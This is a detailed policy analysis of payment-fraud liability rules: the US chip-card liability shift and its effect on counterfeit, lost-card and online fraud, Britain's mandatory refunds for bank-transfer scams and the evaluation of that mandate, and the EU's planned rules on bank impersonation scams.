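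The card networks set different rules for lost and stolen cards. Mastercard, American Express and Discover made the merchant liable if a thief used a stolen chip-and-PIN card at a terminal that couldn't accept PINs. Visa and several debit networks left that loss with the issuer, so their rules gave shops no similar reason to install PIN pads. Most credit card issuers chose signatures anyway. Alter and Neumann explain that the average card user had 3.7 credit cards, and few banks wanted theirs to be the only one that needed a PIN.

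The shift came later for cash machines and fuel pumps. Mastercard moved liability at cash machines in October 2016 and Visa a year later. For fuel pumps, the networks set a date of October 2020 for most domestic cards, which Visa and Mastercard later extended to April 2021 because of the pandemic. There was also an exception for chips that fail to read. The terminal can then use the stripe, and the issuer bears any fraud if it approves the payment and the merchant has correctly marked it as a fallback.

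Merchants who bought chip readers still had to pay for counterfeit fraud until their terminals were certified to process chip payments. Many small and medium-sized merchants were still waiting for certification when the deadline passed. Visa introduced two temporary limits, which lasted until April 2018. From July 2016, issuers could not charge back counterfeit payments of less than $25, and from that October they had to bear the losses themselves after ten counterfeit payments on one account. The second limit corrected a weakness in the original rule. Issuers are best placed to detect and block a copied card, but they have less reason to act quickly when merchants bear the losses.

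### What merchants paid and what they bought

Hayashi and colleagues used chargeback data to compare the year to September 2014 with the first year of the new rule. Their figures for Visa and Mastercard payments without a PIN came from processors that handled a little over 20% of such payments in the first period and about 30% in the second. A third sample, from debit networks that use PINs, covered only the later year. The processors supplied totals rather than data on individual payments, and the two groups only partly overlapped, so a different mix of merchants could account for some of the change.

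Merchants' fraud losses on in-store signature payments rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points. After the shift, merchants lost 9.24 basis points on stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments. Fraud chargebacks on in-store PIN debit payments were below 0.02 basis points overall, and almost as low with a stripe as with a chip.

Issuers bore most of the fraud on chip payments, so the 0.02 figure does not mean that this fraud had nearly vanished. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve report, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) counted fraud regardless of who bore the loss. They found 8.07 basis points of fraud on in-store payments with a chip in 2016 and 9.80 on those without. A thief can still use a stolen chip card, or open an account in someone else's name and receive a genuine one.

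That comparison probably understates how much chips reduced fraud, because chip payments were more often on credit cards, which attract more fraud. The fraud rate on credit cards was 12.2 basis points with a chip and 16.0 without, and on debit cards it was 2.71 with a chip and 5.86 without. Installing a chip reader removed nearly all of a merchant's liability, but chip payments had only about a quarter to a half less fraud. Part of that difference may reflect which merchants installed readers first.

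Merchants' losses also rose at fuel stations, from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points, although liability at the pumps had not yet shifted. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that thieves were exploiting copied magnetic stripes while they still worked. But their fuel-station category also includes in-store sales, where the 2015 deadline presumably applied, so the liability shift may explain part of the rise.

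Merchants with the most to lose tended to install chip readers sooner. After the shift, department stores lost 25.43 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments, and restaurants lost 2.99. Alter and Neumann put the price of a terminal at $200 to $1,000. At those loss rates, a $500 terminal would pay for itself after about $200,000 of stripe sales in a department store and about $1.7 million in a restaurant. In the first year, chips accounted for 32% of in-store spending at department stores, 46% at grocers and 13% at restaurants. This pattern fits with merchants responding to the rule, though big chains may also have got their terminals certified sooner. In a survey before the deadline, a third of small businesses had never heard of EMV.

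Chip adoption took years. According to a 2025 Kansas City Fed briefing by Fumiko Hayashi, chip payments rose from under 5% of in-store payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit and non-prepaid debit cards, and to 60% for prepaid cards. By then the chip was almost universal in western Europe, Canada and Latin America.

Several features made the rule a good incentive to adopt chip readers. Merchants knew that buying a certified reader would end most of their liability for counterfeit cards. The record of each payment shows whether the terminal read a chip, so nobody had to argue over whether the merchant had been careful. The networks could collect the money without going to court, because every merchant that takes cards has a contract that lets its processor deduct chargebacks. They had also announced the date of the shift three or four years in advance. A run of large data breaches,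 which were expensive and embarrassing for retailers, had already put pressure on them to improve card security, but without setting a deadline.

### Counterfeiting with a chip in every wallet

The Federal Reserve has not published separate in-store fraud rates for credit cards since its 2016 figures, so Hayashi used debit-card data from large issuers and split them by the type of network that carried the payment. Visa, Mastercard and Discover are dual-message networks, which send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it. They traditionally relied on signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR and Pulse, grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally require a PIN.

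The table gives fraud in basis points of in-store spending on non-prepaid debit cards. The 2023 figures are approximate and come from applying Hayashi's method to the Federal Reserve's latest survey.

| Type of fraud and network | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, PIN-based | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
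| Lost or stolen, PIN-based | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017, then rose back to its starting level. On PIN-based networks, it rose to 4.4 basis points in 2017 before falling. In Australia and France, the rate for all cards was about 0.1 basis points in 2021.

These are estimates, because Hayashi had to assume that large issuers' payments were split between shops and the internet in the same way as everyone else's, and that all lost-card fraud happened in shops. Neither assumption seems likely to explain a rate 90 times that of France.

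Counterfeiting may have stayed high even though most payments used a chip because thieves could have kept using the magnetic stripe as honest customers moved to chips. For example, if a tenth of in-store payments still used the stripe and all the counterfeiting happened there, an overall rate of 9.1 basis points would mean about 91 basis points on stripe payments.

Fraudsters get the stripe data by skimming. They fit a hidden device to a cash machine, fuel pump or shop terminal to copy the stripe, and often add another to record the PIN. They can then put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. A shop without a chip reader will swipe the card as usual, and a shop with one may fall back to the stripe if the chip fails. FICO found a sharp increase in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023. Hayashi suspects that the increase began earlier and helps explain the rise in counterfeiting up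 to 2021, but the FICO figures don't go back far enough to confirm this.

In 2023, merchants bore about 57% of losses from counterfeit cards on dual-message debit payments, issuers 19% and cardholders most of the rest. Issuers generally pay when a chip terminal falls back to the magnetic stripe, so the merchants' large share suggests that many counterfeit cards are still used at terminals that can't read chips. Some merchants may also be paying because they failed to mark a fallback correctly. If old terminals are the main problem, the rule puts the losses on the right firms, but some of them would still rather pay than upgrade.

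A chip alone does not prevent fraud with lost and stolen cards, because the chip still works for whoever holds the card. The main networks dropped their signature requirement in 2018, leaving many in-store payments with no check on who was holding the card. Lost-card fraud on dual-message networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021. It was lower and rose less on PIN-based networks, although some of these now let customers make small payments without a PIN. PINs do not prevent all of this fraud. In Britain, which requires them, losses on lost and stolen cards more than doubled, from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017, according to *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper.

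Total in-store fraud on dual-message debit networks rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021. Merchants bore 7.9 of this, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. On PIN-based networks, the total fell from 6.5 to 3.7.

Riley (2018), a payments analyst, cites Visa figures showing that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 66% at merchants that had completed the upgrade about two years after the shift. The Federal Reserve data show a much smaller fall, about 27%, on dual-message debit cards between 2015 and 2017, before the rebound. The figures could both be right, because thieves may move from shops with chip readers to shops without them, which reduces fraud at upgraded shops but not total fraud. Visa's figure is useful to a merchant deciding whether to buy a reader, but total fraud is a better test of the rule.

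Even the early fall in the total is hard to attribute to chips. Gerdes and colleagues found that counterfeit fraud on all cards fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016. But the total fraud rate on in-store payments without a chip also fell, from about 12 basis points to 9.8. The stores with the most fraud may have switched to chips first, leaving a safer group behind. Issuers may also have become better at spotting copied cards, or newly liable stores may have watched their customers more closely.

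A convincing causal study would compare total fraud at similar merchants with different deadlines. Fuel pumps offered a chance to do this, but Hayashi and colleagues had data only on the losses fuel stations bore, which can change even when total fraud does not.

### Did the fraud move online?

Other countries' experience gave American merchants reason to expect more online fraud. Alter and Neumann report that counterfeit fraud in Britain fell by 56% between 2005 and 2013, while fraud on remote payments, mostly online, rose by 79% between 2005 and 2008. King found that online fraud in Australia rose sharply in 2014, as liability shifts took effect there. Australian counterfeiting also rose at first, because cash machines did not have to read chips until the end of 2016, but it fell sharply in 2017 once they did.

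Thieves also used copied European cards in the United States, where shops still relied on magnetic stripes. According to Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, half of cross-border fraud on British debit cards took place there. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell significantly in 2016 and 2017. King thinks this was probably due in part to American shops adopting chips. If so, British banks received some of the benefit of the American rule, and American fraud figures don't include it.

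American data for the first year also suggest displacement. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-store card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. If the remote fraud rate had stayed the same, growth in spending would have raised remote fraud only to about $3.8 billion. The other $0.8 billion or so came from a higher fraud rate and is about as much as in-store fraud fell. The match could be a coincidence, and Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data.

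In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, Hayashi (2025) reaches a different conclusion for debit cards. On dual-message networks, the online fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips were common. Over the next two years it rose by under 2 basis points, and in the two years after that by a little over 2. These later increases look like a continuation of the earlier trend rather than a surge.

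The disagreement is partly about data. The card-network survey that Gerdes and colleagues used showed online debit fraud rising by about 3 basis points in one year, from 14.7 to 17.8. The survey covered cards from all issuers, while Hayashi's data covered only large issuers and relied on her assumption about how their payments were divided. Her finding also does not cover credit cards, on which Gerdes and colleagues found more than twice as much fraud by value.

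Hayashi offers two reasons why online fraud might not have surged. First, American merchants and banks already had good tools for catching it by 2015, whereas many other countries had switched to chips when online shopping was still small. Second, thieves had little need to move online because they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops. If the second reason is the main one, the lack of displacement is not much of a success, and removing the stripe could push more fraud online.

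Online fraud has kept growing. Hayashi's method gives a fraud rate of about 20 basis points for dual-message debit cards in 2023. In a survey by the debit network Pulse, the average issuer's rate rose much faster, from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, but the survey weights small and large banks equally.

The 2015 rule did not change who pays for online fraud. Issuers' online losses on dual-message debit payments stayed at around 4 basis points from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4 basis points. Relatively few American merchants use 3-D Secure, the online identity check that shifts this loss to issuers. In France, 73% of merchants supported it by 2017, and King credits such checks with much of the fall in French online fraud in 2016 and 2017. But the French online fraud rate stayed above 20 basis points until 2020 and was higher than the American debit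 rate for most of that time.

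## The United Kingdom's reimbursement mandate for bank-transfer scams

Since 7 October 2024, British payment providers have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The victim's provider pays the refund, then collects half of it from the provider that received the money. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, paid for an outside evaluation of the rule's first year, so there is better evidence on this rule than on most of its kind. Providers invested more in preventing scams. Losses seem to have fallen at first, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, and the figures for 2026 look worse.

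### From a voluntary code to a legal duty

Many British banks were already refunding victims voluntarily. From May 2019 they could sign the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which committed them to refund APP victims unless an exception applied, such as the customer having ignored a warning. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of the relevant payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator paid for, found that signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023 and other providers refunded 17%. The 17% excludes TSB, a bank that never signed the code but ran its own refund guarantee. Signatories differed considerably in how they applied the code, and the provider that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing.

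In 2023 Parliament required the regulator to make refunds compulsory for APP scams on Faster Payments. The Bank of England made similar rules for CHAPS, a system for large transfers with fewer than 200 such scams a year.

| | Voluntary code | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must refund | Signatories | Nearly all providers whose accounts use Faster Payments or CHAPS |
| Who bears the cost | Usually the sending provider | Sending and receiving providers, half each |
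| Carelessness that can defeat a claim | Falling short of the code's expectations | Gross negligence |
| Excess | None | Up to £100, if the sending provider chooses |
| Cap | None | £85,000 per claim |

Under the mandate's standard of caution, a provider can refuse a refund if the customer, through gross negligence, ignored a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam, reported the scam late, failed to answer reasonable questions, or refused to let the police have the details. The customer must also report the scam within 13 months of their last payment to the scammer. Neither the standard of caution nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

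The mandate protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments, payments to crypto exchanges, and transfers to another account the customer controls. It also excludes civil disputes, in which a genuine seller supplies poor goods or none at all.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a mother sends £6,000 in bail money to a mule's account at another bank, then rings her daughter and learns there was no arrest. She reports the scam to her own bank, which has two hours to notify the receiving bank. If the receiving bank acts quickly, it may be able to freeze some of the money.

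Her bank then decides the claim. Tapping past a general message about fraud in the bank's app would hardly count against her, because the standard refers to warnings that the payment is probably a scam. The bank has five business days to refund her. It can pause this period while it asks for more information, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day. It then bills the receiving provider for half of the refund.

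| What happened | She gets back | Each provider pays |
|---|---|---|
| She sent £6,000 and the bank applies the excess | £5,900 | £2,950 |
| She sent £6,000 and was vulnerable | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| She sent £100,000 and the bank pays no more than it must | £85,000 | £42,500 |
| She sent £6,000 to her own account at a crypto exchange, and from there to the scammer | £0 | £0 |

The equal split raised the receiving provider's share of a refund from nothing to half. It also lowered the sending provider's share, so a bank that had signed the code now saves only half the refund when it stops a scam, instead of all of it. Frontier Economics acknowledges that this could have weakened some banks' incentives to prevent scams.

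There was a good case for making receiving providers pay, because some were much worse than others at keeping scammers out. In 2023, the worst providers received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to all the payments they received, as the best. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports a similar gap for early 2024, when fraud rates at smaller firms were 41 times those at the 14 largest banking groups.

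### How the evaluation worked

Frontier Economics obtained monthly data that the regulator required from 23 providers, which handle 95% of Faster Payments between them. The consultancy also ran a voluntary survey with 15 responses and held 25 interviews, 11 with providers and the rest with trade bodies, consumer groups, fraud-technology firms and enforcement or claims specialists.

The mandate applied to every provider from the same day, so there was no control group. Frontier looked at whether behaviour changed most where liability had changed most. Every provider had a new reason to stop scam money coming in, but only those that had not been refunding victims had a strong new reason to stop it going out. This method is weaker than a controlled comparison but much better than comparing totals before and after the mandate. The results cover only scams up to September 2025.

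### What providers invested in

Frontier Economics asked the 23 providers what they had done about APP scams since April 2023. Twenty had expanded their own systems for monitoring outgoing payments and profiling customers. About 15 had changed their warnings, about 12 were intervening with more customers over suspicious payments, and eight had started holding risky payments while they investigated. For incoming payments, providers concentrated on software that detects mule accounts.

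One bank added an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is really on the phone to the customer. The bank says that this, along with new detection rules, cut reported cases of scammers posing as the bank by more than 70%. A check like this is a promising defence against voice cloning because it should work however convincing the caller's voice is, but it doesn't help when the scammer poses as a relative.

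The 12 providers that had not been refunding victims reported about eight significant increases in activity each, against about seven for the 11 that had. The gap is small, and the sorting was subjective. The interviews are more persuasive. One provider outside the code expected its liability to rise to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm bought new machine-learning models and a system for holding suspicious payments. The firm called the effort to reduce this exposure "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half the forecast, although the forecast may have been too high.

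Banks that had signed the code mostly said they would have improved their checks on outgoing payments anyway. They gave the mandate more credit for their work on incoming payments, where their liability had risen from nothing to half of the reimbursement. One large bank said splitting the liability gave its staff "more ammunition from a business case perspective" when they asked for funding to detect money mules.

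Providers improved their fraud controls to keep customers' trust and keep up with more sophisticated scams, as well as to limit their liability. Some providers outside the code were also catching up from weak controls. One large bank's £3.6 million expansion of its fraud team was part of a programme that began in 2021.

Publishing firms' fraud figures seems to have had much less effect. Since October 2023 the regulator has published fraud and refund rates for the 14 largest banking groups, along with figures for smaller firms that receive a lot of scam money. It hoped that customers would avoid the worst performers. Most interviewees had to be prompted before they discussed these figures, and providers mainly used them to compare themselves with rivals. Frontier found no clear sign in account-switching data that customers were leaving banks that ranked badly. A few smaller firms, however,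 worried that a poor ranking would attract attention from supervisors or the press.

### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics compared losses in the mandate's first year with those from April to December 2023, adjusting for the yearly summer peak. Monthly losses over Faster Payments were £6.1 million (21%) lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. As a share of the money sent, losses fell from about 1.8 basis points to 1.2.

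The comparison excludes January to September 2024 because providers could start preparing once the regulator published the final rules in December 2023. Because many of the latest scams had not yet been reported, it also counts only scams that victims reported within six months, which account for about 80% of losses. Other reasonable choices of dates and seasonal adjustments give a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.7 million a month, so the fall does not appear to depend on them.

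It is harder to show that the mandate caused the fall in losses. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the mandate began, the government gave providers more time to hold suspicious payments. The regulator also extended confirmation of payee to more providers in October 2023 and again a year later. Losses at the 14 largest banking groups had already dropped from £389 million in 2022 to £341 million in 2023, and Plenitude Consulting puts losses in the first half of 2024 at 18% below a year earlier. Providers' preparations for the mandate may explain the 2024 fall, but they are less likely to explain the 2023 one.

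The best evidence that the mandate mattered is that the providers with the most fraud made the largest cuts. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no progress. For outgoing fraud, the five worst providers cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Some of this improvement would have happened without the mandate, because a provider that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have had a better year afterwards. But bad luck in 2023 is unlikely to explain why all five providers with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by more than half.

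Frontier concludes that the mandate drove the fall "at least partially". In a statement, the Payment Systems Regulator credits the policy with all of it, which goes beyond the evidence. But fraud might have grown without the mandate, as people made more payments online and scammers got better AI tools. In that case, the effect would be larger than 21% by an unknown amount.

The number of scam payments fell less than their value, from 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose to 44,600 a month by June 2025, more than at the 2023 peak. Most of the growth was in purchase scams and in advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays a small sum expecting a larger one or a job in return. Some providers told Frontier that scammers were getting victims to split large payments into smaller ones to avoid setting off the new checks.

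### Why the banks' figures rose

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. This conflicts with Frontier Economics' finding mainly because Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, and UK Finance by when the bank closed the claim. If a man puts money into a fake fund in March 2024 and finds out in September 2025, UK Finance counts his loss in 2025, although he paid before the mandate began. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, says that victims take as long as 18 months on average to report investment scams.

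UK Finance (2026) objects that assigning scams to the date of payment gives an incomplete picture, because it misses those that victims are slow to notice. The objection is fair, since Frontier could not measure the trend in investment scams, which cost victims more than any other type.

Slow reporting does not explain the whole rise. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figure for claims was 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Frontier Economics found a 20% rise in its own data when it sorted them by date of claim. It presents this as a sign that the two datasets agree, which they do, but the agreement also means that claims for scams that are reported sooner rose. Part of the rise in Frontier's data may be an artefact, because Frontier had to estimate the last three months of 2025 from figures for July to September, when fraud is usually high.

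The latest figures make the slow-reporting explanation less convincing. Business Quarter reports that UK Finance recorded 138,345 APP cases in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year before. About 69% were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods fail to arrive, so a backlog of old cases probably can't explain the increase. Advance-fee cases more than doubled. Investment scams cost £126.3 million, and some of those payments could date from before the mandate. Losses may have fallen for about a year and then risen again as scammers adapted, but Frontier's data stop too early to tell.

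### Three refund rates

Victims got back 65%, 88% or 97% of their money, depending on which losses go into the calculation.

| Rate | What the refunds are a share of |
|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed APP losses over Faster Payments, including many that the mandate excludes |
| 88% | Losses in claims that providers judged eligible for a refund |
| 97% | Claims within the scope of the policy |

The 65% is Frontier Economics' figure, and it is the only one that can be fairly compared with the period before the mandate, when the equivalent was 54%. The 88% comes from the online dashboard of the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Its denominator excludes claims that providers rejected but includes the £100 excess, losses above the cap and some individual payments that providers refused to cover. The regulator's statement on the evaluation gives the 97% without a formula. Removing those items from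 the denominator would raise the 88%, so the regulator may have arrived at the 97% that way.

Together, the first two rates imply that for every £100 victims lost, providers accepted claims for about £74 as eligible and refunded £65 of that. These figures are approximate because the rates come from different data. The dashboard compares its 88% with a 61% rate that UK Finance reported for 2024. The regulator warns that the two rates differ in scope, but the comparison still makes the improvement look much larger than the 11 points Frontier found.

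A victim's chances of a refund also depend on where she banks. Refund rates ranged from 48% to 94% of losses at providers that had followed the voluntary code, and from 21% to 45% at the others. Some of that gap reflects record-keeping and how many customers paid crypto exchanges, but providers also judge similar customers differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none for that reason. The share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across providers. The reimbursement cap matters less, since it covers more than 95% of eligible losses.

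### Whether the mandate paid for itself

Frontier Economics estimates that the mandate and the published data together cost providers £44 million to £56 million a year. Between £31 million and £42 million of this went on preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. The estimate excludes refunds because they move losses from victims to providers without changing the total lost. Refunds came to about the same amount as before, because providers refunded a larger share of a smaller total loss.

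| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP losses | +73 |
| Providers' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Main estimate** | **+17 to +29** |
| Fall in scams not yet reported, if they followed the same trend | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the mandate caused all of it | −39 |
| **Wider estimate** | **−4 to +8** |

The main estimate attributes the entire fall in losses to the mandate. If the cost figures are right, the mandate would need to have caused at least 60% of the fall to break even, or 77% at the higher cost. The costs are also uncertain because the 17 firms that reported them found it hard to separate spending caused by the policies from what they would have spent anyway.

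The sum also leaves out the cost to honest customers of delayed payments, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the main estimate would leave between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million, so in money alone the mandate seems to have roughly broken even. Frontier believes the true balance is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the mandate. The sum also excludes distress, although 85% of victims in a survey reported long-term effects and Frontier estimates there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year.

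Consumers gained from the mandate, and providers paid for it. Frontier estimates that consumers gained £39 million a year from the higher refund rate and £34 million from avoiding losses they would otherwise have borne themselves. The sum, £73 million, equals the fall in losses because the total that providers refunded did not change.

### Careless customers and false claims

The British data so far offer little support for Zelle's warning that guaranteed refunds would invite more scams. Providers rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. The share of claimants who had claimed before was growing, but that trend began before the mandate and did not speed up afterward. Consumer groups told Frontier Economics there was no evidence of widespread moral hazard.

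This is a weak test, however, because few people know about the mandate, and a refund they have never heard of is unlikely to make them careless. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of it. In a later survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), 71% of victims were unaware of it and 49% had not tried to get their money back. Some victims may learn to expect refunds, since 53% of those who had received one were confident of being refunded in future, compared with 30% of those who had not. The low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers are careful either, because providers say that gross negligence is hard to establish.

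If refunds make people careless, the effect will probably appear first in small purchases. One provider complained that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace no longer has any reason to check the seller. Purchase-scam payments rose by more than 10% after the mandate began, but other changes could also explain the rise. Online shopping was growing, and scammers had a reason to switch to small payments, which banks find very hard to tell from ordinary ones.

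Few claims have been proven false, either. Providers rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer was lying. The number of claims they suspected were false rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600, though a handful of medium-sized and large providers accounted for the whole increase. One provider said that a first false claim will very probably succeed because there is so little time to investigate. More commonly, customers report a bad purchase as a scam. For every £100 of confirmed scam losses, providers rejected another £16 in claims as civil disputes. Nobody recorded these claims before the mandate, so it is impossible to know whether they have increased.

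### Smaller providers and delayed payments

Frontier Economics found no clear evidence in the first year that refunds were driving small payment firms out of business, as some in the industry had feared. For most firms, annual refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, of up to 2.6% of revenue. Frontier calculates that a cost of that size would reduce a typical bank's return on equity from 12.5% to 11.7%, but a young firm with thin profits would find it harder to absorb.

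The mandate is partly meant to create an uneven burden, since firms that let in more scam money should pay more. Some of the unevenness is harder to justify, because the sending provider decides each claim and the receiving provider has to pay half of any refund the sending provider approves. Some interviewees said that large banks were reluctant to investigate small claims that smaller receiving providers wanted to examine before paying. For a large bank, an investigation can easily cost more than its half of the refund.

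Providers are also questioning and delaying more payments, especially those going abroad or to crypto exchanges and those from customers who seem vulnerable. The use of Faster Payments has kept growing, and Frontier found little evidence of wider harm. But total use is a crude measure of harm, because a customer whose bank holds up a house deposit for two days will still use Faster Payments the following week.

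### Where the fraud went

The rise in international scams is the clearest sign of displacement. Consumers' losses on payments to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, while claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. The timing is consistent with displacement. If British mule accounts become harder to open, a scammer can ask the victim to pay an account abroad, and neither bank then has to refund her. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought some fraud had moved abroad this way, but the data can't show how much. The £39 million in the cost-benefit calculation is a worst case for international payments because it counts all the growth as displacement.

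Losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, according to estimates based on 13 providers. They had been rising since the spring of 2023, before the regulator settled the final rules. Most providers included these payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting these losses from the mandate's benefits would count them twice. Their inclusion also means that losses on the payments the mandate does cover probably fell by more than £73 million a year. Scammers may have shifted to payments the mandate excludes, but the growing popularity of cryptocurrency could have produced much the same pattern.

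These exclusions disadvantage victims of investment scams. For example, someone who sees a deepfake of Elon Musk and sends a scammer their savings through their own account at a crypto exchange has no right to a refund under the mandate, however convincing the video was.

### Platforms and phone networks pay nothing

Banks complain mainly that the mandate leaves out the firms through which scammers find their victims. UK Finance says that only its industry refunds victims and that "this is not stopping fraud". A fraud-technology company told Frontier Economics that "there are only so many payments you can stop".

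| Where the scam began | Share of cases, 2024 report | Share of losses, 2024 report | Share of cases, first half of 2026 | Share of losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | 69% | 30% | 58% | 33% |
| Phone networks | 12% | 31% | 16% | 33% |

Frontier Economics cites the 2024 figures from a report by the regulator, and Business Quarter reports the 2026 figures from UK Finance. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, so the drop in platforms' share of cases is not necessarily a trend. Both sets rely on data from banks, which would benefit if other industries had to pay.

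Platforms account for a much larger share of cases than of losses because so many of their cases are small purchase scams. Phone scams are fewer but cause larger losses on average. If Britain ever made these industries share the cost, the amount each owed would depend heavily on how the government divided it. On the 2026 figures, platforms would owe £58 million of every £100 million if it went by number of cases, but £33 million if it went by losses. Phone networks would owe £16 million by cases and £33 million by losses. Where a scam starts also doesn't show who could have stopped it. A marketplace can verify its sellers, whereas a phone network may have carried a call that looked ordinary.

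Still, the banks are right about the incentives. The mandate divides the whole cost of a refund between two payment providers, so a platform saves nothing on refunds by removing a scam ad. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has drafted a code on fraudulent advertising, and UK Finance wants the regulator to impose tougher duties on high-risk platforms. UK Finance also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and has proposed that technology and phone companies contribute money. Unlike the European Union's planned rules, UK rules give banks no special right to recover refunds from platforms.

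### What the regulator is doing next

The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard, last updated on 30 July 2026, shows that providers refunded £316 million in the mandate's first 18 months. The £72.6 million they paid in the first quarter of 2026 was the highest quarterly figure so far. Eligible claims rose by 5% from the previous quarter to about 58,400, but were 6% lower than in the third quarter of 2025. Providers rejected 2% of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough.

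Higher refunds do not necessarily mean more fraud. The dashboard leaves out payments made before 7 October 2024, so in the early months it could not include scams that victims had taken a year to notice, and these have been accumulating since. In October 2025, the Payment Systems Regulator said that a 15% fall in claims over the first nine months, compared with a year earlier, showed that providers were stopping more fraud. But excluding older payments would have caused some of that fall even if providers had stopped no more fraud than before.

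The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on claims that providers cannot resolve within 35 business days. The consultation may also cover clearer guidance on the caution expected of customers, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. The regulator also plans to publish figures on the platforms and services that scammers used most in 2024 and 2025, and to consult on collecting such data every year. Publishing fraud rates did little to change banks' behaviour, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to have more effect on platforms.

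The regulator has also been discussing the 13-month reporting limit with banks and consumer groups. If victims take 18 months on average to report investment scams, many could miss the deadline, though the two periods may not start on the same day. Frontier had only 12 months of data under the mandate, so it could not measure this effect. The regulator expects to announce its decisions in May 2027 and to bring in any changes within the following six months.

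## The European Union's plan to let banks recover refunds from platforms

The European Union is close to adopting a law that would let banks recover some scam refunds from the online services that hosted the scam. Under the Payment Services Regulation, a bank would have to refund a customer if a scammer deceived the customer by posing as that bank. If the scam began with illegal content that a platform or website host knew about and left up, the bank could claim the refund from that firm. But banks could recover only refunds they owe, and the EU rules would require refunds for many fewer scams than the British mandate does.

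The final wording is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April. The Council represents the 27 national governments.

### Posing as the bank

Article 59 protects consumers, not businesses. It applies when a scammer pretends to be a customer's bank, "using communication channels attributed to" the bank, and persuades the customer to authorise a payment. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, list the bank's email address, phone number, website and app as examples of these channels, and they include fake websites that mirror the real one. The article therefore covers a scammer who makes the bank's number appear on the victim's phone, which is known as spoofing. It may not cover a scammer who calls from an unknown mobile number and merely claims to work for the bank,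 and courts will probably have to settle that question. The same rules apply whether or not the caller uses a cloned voice.

The customer must tell her bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and report it to the police. Once the bank has her notice and the police report, it has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal and tell her where to complain. British banks normally have five days, but the EU refund has no cap or excess. The customer has at most 18 months from the payment to report the fraud, compared with 13 in Britain.

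A bank can refuse a refund if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and the bank bears the burden of proof. Before concluding either, it must ask the customer what happened. It can't treat the customer's silence alone as proof, or expect evidence they could not reasonably have, such as a recording of the call.

The recitals describe gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a PIN beside the card where anyone could read it. Under the recitals, courts should also consider how sophisticated the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same type before, and whether the bank gave her a specific warning. A convincing imitation of the bank should therefore help her claim. But the recitals acknowledge that EU countries interpret gross negligence very differently, and only encourage the EU's European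 Banking Authority to issue guidelines. Even under a single national rule, British providers differ widely in the share of claims they reject because the customer was careless, so refund rates could vary a lot across Europe.

If the scammer steals the customer's login details and makes the payment himself, the payment is unauthorised and Article 56 would apply instead. Article 56 would let a bank that suspects gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding the customer. The EU's highest court ruled in case C-70/25 that current law does not allow this.

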